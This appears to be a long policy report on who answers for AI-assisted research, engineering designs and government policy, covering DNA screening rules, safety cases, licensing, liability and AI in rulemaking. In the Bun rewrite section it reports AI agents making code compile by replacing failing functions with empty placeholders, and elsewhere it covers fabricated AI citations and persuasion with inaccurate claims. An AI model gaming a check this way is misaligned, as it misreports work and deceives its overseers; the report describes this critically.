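### Orders for synthetic DNA

A genetic design is only information until someone makes the molecule. Laboratories can order DNA from specialist companies or print it on a benchtop machine. Screening compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who is requesting it.

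A 2024 US framework asked DNA suppliers to examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. On 13 October 2026, its standard was due to change from judging a sequence by what it resembles to judging it by what it does. The change matters because AI tools can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers less than two weeks before the change.

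On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether suppliers can catch them.

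If the vaccine agent ordered an altered gene, the supplier would check the sequence and confirm that the university was a genuine customer. It might not learn that an agent had placed the order or that no biosafety committee had seen the new plan. The university has a strong reason to require a person to approve such orders, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

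The policy's largest gap is privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, which it does not cover. Suppliers may choose to screen every customer, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to the whole US market. Two bipartisan bills could be the basis for such a law.

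*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes experts who see other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but leaves many older ones in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do everything the policy requires in so short a time.

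Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding biosecurity rules as part of a European Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep their American customers.

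### How much review should a project need?

King proposes that every institution draw up a responsibility map before it uses an autonomous scientific system. The map would name the people who may authorise each kind of experiment, watch it, suspend it, verify its conclusions, investigate failures and report incidents. It would also state who is legally and ethically accountable. In the vaccine laboratory, the principal investigator might authorise a new storage temperature, while only the biosafety committee could authorise a genetic change.

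The institution would also need a safety case before using an advanced system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. King adds independent evaluation, limited permissions, complete logs, periodic reassessment and the ability to suspend the system at once. He would increase a system's autonomy only after it had proved reliable at a lower level, and he would not treat success in one kind of work, such as reviewing literature, as evidence that the system can do another, such as running a chemistry laboratory. The assessment should cover the models, instruments and people together, because a new connection to a robot or a supplier can make a safe model dangerous.

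All this could slow harmless research. King himself warns that requiring human approval for every action may delay science without making it more reliable. Suppose the vaccine agent changes its plan 200 times in a month and 195 of the changes concern temperature or timing. If the biosafety committee spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 50 hours, and its members might be tired when they reached the genetic alteration. Esvelt expects the DNA rules alone to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety staff.

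King would match oversight to the possible harm, the uncertainty, the system's record and whether anyone could reverse the action. The committee could approve a range of experiments in advance, such as any storage time at temperatures between −80°C and 40°C with the unaltered virus. The agent could then change its plan freely within that range, but the permission system would block anything outside it until the right body agreed. A new organism, a genetic change, a new supplier or a new use of patients' data would each require a fresh decision. The committee would then consider five changes instead of 200.

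This arrangement depends on somebody setting the range well. Researchers who want quick approval have a reason to describe their work as low-risk, and an agent might combine permitted steps in a way the committee did not foresee. The committee could guard against both by examining a random sample of the changes the system allowed without review. If it found one that should have required approval, it could narrow the range and check earlier changes of the same kind.

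## Who is responsible for engineering designed by AI?

Several bodies can stop a research project, but in engineering one named person or company is usually responsible for a design. Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI agent to design a lighter bracket to hold a fuel pump in a small aircraft. The agent tries thousands of shapes in simulation and returns one that looks like bone, weighs 40% less than the old part and is unlike anything the company has made before.

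The design would normally pass through five stages. Engineers write the requirements, such as the loads the bracket must carry. Someone who did not design the part verifies that it meets the requirements. A named engineer signs the design, and the aviation authority certifies the aircraft that contains it. The manufacturer then monitors the part in service, because some faults appear only after years of vibration.

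AI makes the first stage, writing the requirements, more important. Human designers often leave in material that no requirement calls for, through habit or caution, while an agent told to minimise weight removes it. If the requirements omit the fact that mechanics sometimes lean on a bracket, the new part may snap under a load that the old one happened to be strong enough to bear.

### Responsible charge

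US states license engineers who work on projects such as bridges and water systems. A licensed engineer may put a seal on a design only after being in responsible charge of it, which the profession's model law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, adds that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, not just review the drawings afterwards.

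That rule is demanding for AI-produced designs, because the easiest way to use an agent is to let it finish and then review the result. NSPE's ethics board considered such a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer whose usual reviewer had retired used AI to draft both a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the plans only cursorily. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

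The board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It accepted that the engineer had kept control of the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and omitting technical citations. It found that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had not been in responsible charge of them. The board compared the AI tool to an intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints beforehand, then challenge and understand the result. It was less consistent on disclosure. In its discussion, the board found that AI had shaped the work enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it.

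Other professional bodies hold the engineer responsible too. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, concludes that the licensed engineer remains responsible however a firm uses AI.

NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, adopted a statement in 2025 that tells engineers to check AI outputs independently and document the methods, data and assumptions. The statement does not bind engineers by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

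North Carolina's licensing board is more demanding. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to keep detailed records and be able to answer questions about their decisions and reproduce the output without any AI program. If reproducing the output means arriving at the same bracket shape unaided, the rule excludes most designs that an agent finds by searching thousands of options. The rule is workable if the engineer only has to confirm by separate calculation that the shape can carry its loads. The second reading seems more sensible, since the bracket's strength does not depend on how someone found its shape.

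Licensing also leaves out much of engineering. Most US states exempt people who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so the bracket might never need an engineer's seal. Few software engineers hold licences, and NCEES ended its software engineering exam in 2019 after 81 people had taken it in the first five sittings. NSPE wants people who design or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

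### How a safety case works

When no engineer has to seal a design, the company can still set out why it believes the design is safe. Nuclear, rail and offshore oil companies have long done this with safety cases, which have four steps.

1. The company makes a claim, such as "the bracket will hold the pump for 20,000 flight hours under all approved flying conditions".
2. It gives an argument that breaks the claim into smaller claims, which together would make it true.
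3. It supplies evidence for each smaller claim.
4. Someone independent challenges the case by looking for ways in which the claim could still be false.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have listed every load | Flight measurements and maintenance records | Do mechanics lean on the bracket? |
| The shape can carry those loads | Simulations and tests to breaking point | Did the simulation and the tests use the same wrong load? |
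| Each printed part matches the design | X-ray scans and samples from each batch | Could a scan miss a pore large enough to start a crack? |
| Inspectors will find a crack before the part fails | Crack-growth tests and an inspection schedule | Can an inspector see inside the curved shape? |

If a challenge succeeds, the company has to find better evidence, change the part or narrow the claim, perhaps to 5,000 flight hours.

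A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that a careful case would have revealed the fire risk. AI could make this failure more common, because a language model can quickly write a well-organised case for a bad design. The challenger therefore needs separate access to the evidence and a reason to find faults.

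### Simulation and physical tests

A simulator can test the bracket under thousands of combinations of load and temperature, but every result depends on the same equations and assumptions. Small errors in the predicted stress can cause large errors in the predicted life of a part. In a common model of metal fatigue, a part's life is inversely proportional to a power of the stress on it. If that power is five and the simulator underestimates the stress by a sixth, the real stress is 1.2 times the predicted stress, and the part lasts about 40% as long as predicted (1 ÷ 1.2⁵).

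Searching for the best design makes simulator errors more likely to matter. If the simulator overestimates the strength of some shapes, those shapes will score well, and an agent that compares thousands of candidates will tend to pick one of them. The winning design therefore needs to be checked by a different method.

A physical test includes effects that the programmers forgot, such as a rough surface left by the printer, but the company can afford only a few tests. If it tests ten brackets and all survive, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of brackets would fail the same test (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Engineers partly make up for the small number of tests by testing parts at higher loads than they expect in service, and they use the measurements to correct the simulator.

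### When the standards do not fit the design

Engineering standards record what went wrong with earlier designs. A standard for machined brackets may specify where cracks usually start, which doesn't help if a printed bracket cracks somewhere else. The part could meet every rule and still be unsafe, or fail a rule that has no bearing on its safety. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) finds aviation certification similarly inflexible when engines use new technology or energy sources.

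Under Part 21 of the US aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write special conditions for a novel feature that existing standards do not adequately cover, as it did for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Boeing's tests had found no sign that overheating would spread from one cell to the next, but it did spread in service. People designed those batteries, so the case is not evidence about AI, but it shows that rules and tests written for a new design can miss how it fails.

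The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, face the same problem.

| | Aircraft (FAA) | Nuclear power (NRC) | Medical devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the design | The company that holds the design approval | The company that applies for or holds the licence | The manufacturer |
| Who checks it | The company shows that it complies, and the FAA or people it authorises review the evidence | People other than the original designers, then the NRC | The manufacturer, then the FDA for many riskier devices |
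| What happens if it is novel | The FAA writes special conditions | The company must show by analysis, tests, experience or a prototype that the safety features work | A device without a comparable predecessor usually needs a fuller application |
| What happens in service | The company reports certain failures, and the FAA can order repairs | Companies report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | The manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |

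All three regulators hold a company responsible for a design whether a person or an AI agent produced it. But their rules assume human designers. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations lets the checkers work for the same company as the designers, as long as they are different people. It does not settle whether two copies of one AI model would count as independent. They probably shouldn't, because both copies could have learned the same mistake.

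In a paper for aviation directors in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that an AI tool itself may need no qualification, or formal approval for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the bracket's manufacturer relied on the agent's own stress figures without such a check, the agent would need qualification to a level that matched the risk. Verifying outputs is practical because developers replace AI models every few months, and the manufacturer can keep the same checks when the model changes.

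### When the AI is part of the product

The bracket contains no AI. Its shape stays the same after certification, and engineers can test it like any other metal part. But an AI system that helps fly the aircraft may have to respond to situations its developers never tested, so the regulator has to assess how the system behaves as well as how the company designed it.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. Designers often can't do this for a machine-learning system, because it gets much of its behaviour from data. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. Engineers can test a fixed version before releasing it, but a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in the tests. The roadmap also rejects the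 idea of AI as a "copilot". As automation takes over tasks from the pilot, responsibility moves to the system's designer and never to the AI.

European rules for such systems are still incomplete. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and further guidance in June 2026. The guidance also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent during operation. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

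Carchidi (2026) argues in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that today's most capable models cannot meet the standard for safety-critical use because they guarantee neither accurate outputs nor the same output for the same input. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. His objection is much weaker for AI used only in design, because even if an agent proposes a different bracket every time, the manufacturer needs only one good one and can test it before flight.

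A manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it intends to make to the AI and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA must still review any other significant change.

### What can one signature cover?

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised AI agents that ported Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and developed the model he used, so he has a reason to present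 the project favourably.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the writing agent's reasoning. Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand when a mistake recurred. When he asked them at one stage to make the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

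The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days. None of that code worked yet, and the agents spent most of the remaining time making it compile and pass Bun's existing tests. Those tests did not depend on Zig, so they could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. They made nearly 1.4 million checks on one operating system. Sumner merged the code after the whole suite had passed on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

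The new version fixed 128 old bugs but introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that had worked before. The team has since fixed the regressions, most of which came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a command that updated a list of files sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so the feature worked during development but failed in the released version. Sumner had reviewed the port partly by reading the old and new code side by side, which is a poor way to find faults in lines that look alike.

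He read a lot of the code but could not have read it all carefully. The change added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. To finish in 11 days, he would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour without sleeping.

No licensing rule required Sumner to be in responsible charge of Bun, but the concept is a useful test. He fits much of NSPE's definition because he was active from conception to completion, chose the method, could reject any change and already knew the original program well. He would struggle to meet North Carolina's requirement of full professional knowledge of every aspect of the work. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand.

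Engineers sign for work they have not inspected in full. When they sign for a steel bridge, they rely on a tested welding procedure, trained welders and inspections of a sample of the welds. Sumner's signature similarly covered a process and the evidence that it worked. But engineers know a good deal about how welds fail, and much less about the faults that 64 cooperating agents might introduce. Anyone who signs for work on this scale should therefore state which parts a person read, which parts only AI reviewed, and which tests were outside the agents' control.

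Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old program showed what the new one should do, a reference that an agent designing something new lacks. Bun's team could also repair the port after release, because a software fix can go out within hours, whereas engineers can't repair a bracket in flight. The team could also release the port in stages. Sumner did not treat merging the code as approval for a full release, and users could first try a test version. Anthropic put the port into its programming tool Claude Code in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the tool.

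### Who pays when a design fails?

A person injured by a badly designed bridge usually has to show that the engineer was negligent, meaning less careful than a competent professional would have been. A signature or certificate does not by itself decide who pays. An engineer who sealed AI-generated plans after a cursory review would struggle to defend against such a claim. The engineer's insurer might pay the claim and then try to recover the money from the AI developer, but software contracts often limit what a developer owes.

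Products follow different rules. EU Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive but keeps its principle that a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and also covers digital manufacturing files, such as the file that tells a printer how to make the bracket.

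If the bracket broke and injured a passenger, the passenger would have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. The passenger could sue the makers of the aircraft and the bracket, and if both were liable, either might have to pay the full compensation. A claim against the developer of the AI design tool would be harder, because the tool is not a component of the aircraft. The passenger would probably have to show that the tool was defective and that its defect caused the injury. No court has yet applied the new rules to such a case.

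A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence could matter for a shape that no one has used before. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available, so it would not be enough to show that the company's own engineers did not understand the agent's design. Member states may exclude the defence for some kinds of product.

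The directive leaves gaps. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not property used only for business, so an airline would have to recover the cost of a grounded fleet in other ways. A bridge is not a product under the directive, although the steel in it is. An engineer's advice is not a product either, because it is a service. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

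An injured person could find it very difficult to prove a defect in a complex design. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs and the simulation results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. A manufacturer would find that presumption hard to rebut if it kept no record of how the agent reached its design or who checked it.

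## Who is responsible for policy advised by AI?

Engineers can load a bracket until it breaks and compare the result with their prediction. Policy rarely allows such a test. If the health ministry follows its agent's advice on waiting times, the effect may take years to appear, and by then the budget, the number of patients and perhaps the government will have changed. Hospitals also respond to the policy. If the ministry starts to count patients who wait more than a year, managers may treat someone who has waited 51 weeks before a sicker patient who joined the list last month. And people who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether the policy worked.

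### Forecasts and value judgments

A recommendation combines forecasts with value judgments, and the ministry can later check only the forecasts against events. Suppose the agent compares two measures that cost the same. Evening clinics would shorten the wait by four weeks for 30,000 patients, saving 120,000 patient-weeks. A special team for the longest waits would shorten it by 40 weeks for 2,000 patients, saving 80,000 patient-weeks. The clinics are better if every week counts equally, but the team is better if a week counts more than 1.5 times as much for the patients who wait longest.

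The agent can forecast the savings and calculate the figure of 1.5, but it cannot determine from data how much more the longest waits ought to matter. A survey would show what patients think, but someone still has to decide. In a democracy, that should be an official whom voters can remove, or someone who answers to such an official.

The ministry can score the agent's forecasts, except those about the measure it rejected, because it never sees that measure's results. One common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent gives the clinics an 80% chance of opening on time, it scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if they do and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and an adviser who always says 50% gets 0.25. The ministry would need many forecasts to judge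 the agent, so it should ask for some that it can check within months, such as how many nurses will accept evening shifts.

Forecasts and values can be hard to separate. By counting patient-weeks, the agent left out pain and lost earnings. When it took "waiting times" to mean the average wait, it made a political choice on the minister's behalf. The memorandum should list the measures the agent left out and show whether using any of them would change the recommendation.

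### Who answers for the decision?

In Britain, the minister answers to Parliament for the decision, even when the advice was wrong. The official who prepared the memorandum answers to the minister for its accuracy and for explaining what the agent did. Parliament can question both, refuse funding or change the law. The National Audit Office can report on whether the ministry spent the money well, but the National Audit Act 1983 does not let it question the merits of policy objectives. Courts rule on whether the minister had the power to act and followed a fair procedure, but do not choose between lawful policies. In the United States, the head of a federal agency usually answers to the president, Congress and the courts.

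Blame does not always follow this order. After the British government abandoned Ofqual's algorithmic grades in August 2020, the head of the regulator stood down and the prime minister replaced the education department's most senior official, but the education secretary kept his post. The supplier of an AI model is even further removed, because it answers to the ministry under a contract but is not accountable to anyone for the choice of policy.

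### Delegation, reasons and consultation

Ministers cannot personally make every decision issued in their name. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its food factory. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was legally the minister's, because the minister answers to Parliament for it. The court assumed a human official working under the minister's authority and did not consider software. It is safer for an official to use an AI agent's analysis but make the decision personally. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it has arguably not done so.

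For most binding federal rules in the United States, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and state the basis and purpose of the final rule. Section 706 requires courts to set aside rules that are arbitrary or capricious. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) notes that courts often examine rules closely for errors of fact or logic. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the Department of Transportation's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

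A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any rule, including one that officials chose for other reasons. That justification may look like the statement the Act requires, but it doesn't give courts or the public the agency's reasons for acting. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

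In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court endorsed four requirements for a lawful consultation: a public body must consult while its proposal is still open to change, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. It is unclear how much a minister can rely on an AI summary of the responses to meet the last requirement.

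However, Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that US agencies generally seek technical information from comments and that commenters are not a representative sample. Consultation is therefore not a vote, and one hospital manager who explains why evening clinics would fail may be more useful than 10,000 identical letters.

### Drafting federal rules

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 staff how Google's Gemini model could draft regulations. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use Gemini in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. According to the notes of one meeting, the department's general counsel said, "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30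 days.

The presenter typed in a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the federal code. The presenter was not very concerned about invented content because he expected staff to catch it. But a proofreader who corrects a wrong date may not notice that the draft never considered an obvious alternative, the kind of omission that lost the department its case in 1983. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

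There is good evidence for the plan but much less about its use. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

Reports conflict about the use of AI at another department. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the practice, says the Department of Housing and Urban Development used a tool called SweetREX to review regulations, presumed its advice was correct and made staff justify any disagreement in writing. Public Citizen, another critic, says it is unclear whether the department used the tool and that the department has not commented. If the first account is right, the arrangement would encourage automation bias, because agreeing with the tool took less work than disagreeing. The department could have required staff to give written reasons for agreeing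 as well.

### Official documents with invented references

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. Journalists then questioned some of its academic references. The department in charge of the draft investigated, confirmed that several references were fictitious and withdrew the draft on 26 April, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). At least six of the 67 academic citations were fictitious, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026).

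South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation for the fake sources in the draft AI policy was that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). In an interview carried by African Business, he accepted responsibility for the lack of oversight and promised accountability inside the department (*South Africa's AI policy withdrawn after AI-generated citations found*, 2026). The draft had passed through both the department and the Cabinet, and each apparently assumed that someone else had checked the references.

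Removing a false reference doesn't fix the argument that relied on it. In 2025 a White House report on children's health claimed that doctors overprescribed asthma drugs in an estimated 25% to 40% of mild cases, and cited an article that does not exist. The doctor listed as its first author called the claim an overgeneralisation of his research. PolitiFact found that the corrected report dropped the figures but still said there was evidence of overprescription. Software can check whether sources exist, but a person has to read the real ones and reconsider every claim that relied on a nonexistent one.

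### Sorting the public's comments

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the tool labels each response with the themes it mentions. In the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked the labels on 87,738 responses about disability benefits.

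In the main phase, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses. The evaluation also measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Consult and a reviewer scored 0.82, while two reviewers scored 0.71 with each other. The developers conclude that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

That conclusion is too generous, because reviewers saw Consult's labels before making their own judgments. If two reviewers each independently change the labels on 27% of responses, each agrees fully with Consult on 73%, but both leave the labels unchanged on only 53% (0.73²). Reviewers who start from Consult's labels will therefore tend to agree more with the tool than with each other, even if it is no better than they are. The median check took 19 seconds. Reviewers also added almost three times as many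 labels as they removed, which suggests that Consult was more likely to miss a theme than to apply one that didn't belong.

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute tested a similar tool without this problem. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that people labelled the answers to 11 questions without seeing the tool's labels, which scored 0.75 against theirs. In live consultations, where people corrected the tool's labels, the score was 0.93. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the labels first may explain only part of the gap. The lower figure is still the better guide to how often the tool would agree with an independent analyst.

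The blind test also showed that the tool found only about 75% of the themes that people had identified. The tool cannot apply a label that isn't on its list, so department staff read a random sample of responses and correct the list before the tool uses it. Checking individual labels afterwards is optional. Focusing on the list is a sensible use of limited time, although a random sample can easily miss a point that only one person made. The tool looks for rare themes, but the main scores are weak evidence of whether it would find the hospital manager's warning.

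Both tools are already in use. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reports that the transport department has rolled its tool out. Public Sector Executive reports that, for a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours verifying the results. If those 22 hours were the total staff time, the experts had less than two seconds per response and cannot have read them all. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations, with officials reviewing the themes but not every response.

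### Can an adviser be too persuasive?

A minister may find an AI adviser convincing even when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Most of these conversations lasted no more than about 15 minutes.

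The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had prepared for the topics and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat, and AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

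AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (r = 0.05).

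No experiment tested officials receiving advice. The AI had instructions to persuade, whereas a ministry would ask for a balanced analysis. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and they had no duty to get the answer right. Officials also know more about their subject, but AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less).

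When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minister who signs the memorandum the same week may do so before the influence fades. The study is a good reason not to assume that a convincing memorandum is correct, though it does not show that AI advice will mislead ministers. The ministry could limit the number of claims in the memorandum, require a source for each, and have someone who has not talked to the agent check them.

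### Where AI could improve on present practice

Governments also make mistakes without AI. Officials sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, while the transport department's tool processes all of them. The department estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and that using it for all such consultations could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. People also label responses inconsistently. Two reviewers in the Consult evaluation chose identical labels for only 65% of responses, even though both had started from the same suggestions.

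AI can also help with work that agencies tend to postpone. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, considers tools that find outdated rules, duplicated requirements and wrong cross-references. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that machine-readable rules would help people find and comment on the parts that affect them.

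Faster drafting can also have a large benefit. If a transport safety rule would prevent ten deaths a year, a two-year delay means 20 more deaths. But a faulty rule produced faster may save nobody, especially if a court strikes it down. The case for using AI is therefore much stronger for finding a wrong cross-reference, which an official can confirm in a minute, than for choosing what a rule should require.

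### Comparing the remedies

Public Citizen (2026) opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking, but it expects the practice to continue, so it recommends ways to reduce the harm. Governments that use AI advice have at least four remedies for different faults.

| Remedy | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent analyses | An error or assumption peculiar to one model or team | Similar models may make the same mistake |
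| Published prompts and assumptions | A misread goal or a leading question | Outsiders may not have time to read them |
| Dissenting options | A good alternative that the agent dropped early | The alternative may be deliberately weak |
| A pilot with an end date | A wrong forecast | Results take time, and the pilot sites may be unusual |

A second, independent analysis is worth the cost for large decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing hospital departments. To avoid confirmation bias, the ministry should give the second team the original question and data but not the first memorandum. If the two analyses disagree, officials can trace the difference to a particular figure or assumption. Agreement is weaker evidence when both teams used the same model.

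Publishing prompts and assumptions takes much less work. A reader who saw that the agent had minimised the average wait could object before the minister decided. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. The same prompt can give different results with another model or dataset, so to address that concern the ministry should also publish which model and data it used. It may have to withhold patients' data or confidential legal advice.

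Someone who prefers a different measure should write the case for the dissenting option. If the agent writes both cases, it can make the option it recommends look better by arguing weakly for the other. Alternatives also matter to the public. In *Moseley*, the Supreme Court ruled a consultation unlawful because Haringey council had asked residents about a cut to council tax support without telling them about other ways to cover the shortfall.

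A pilot is the only one of the four that tests a forecast against what actually happens. The ministry could choose hospitals at random to open evening clinics and compare their waits with those at the other hospitals. Suppose changes in average waits normally vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of three weeks. With ten hospitals in each group, the pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about four weeks. It would need about 40 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a two-week improvement.

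The ministry should publish its forecast and its measure of success before the pilot starts. The pilot should run long enough for the effect to appear. If the clinics close at the end of the pilot unless the minister renews them, their supporters have to produce evidence that they worked. The minister would still have to make a value judgment if the clinics shortened the average wait but left the longest waits unchanged.

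## Who oversees the developers of the underlying models?

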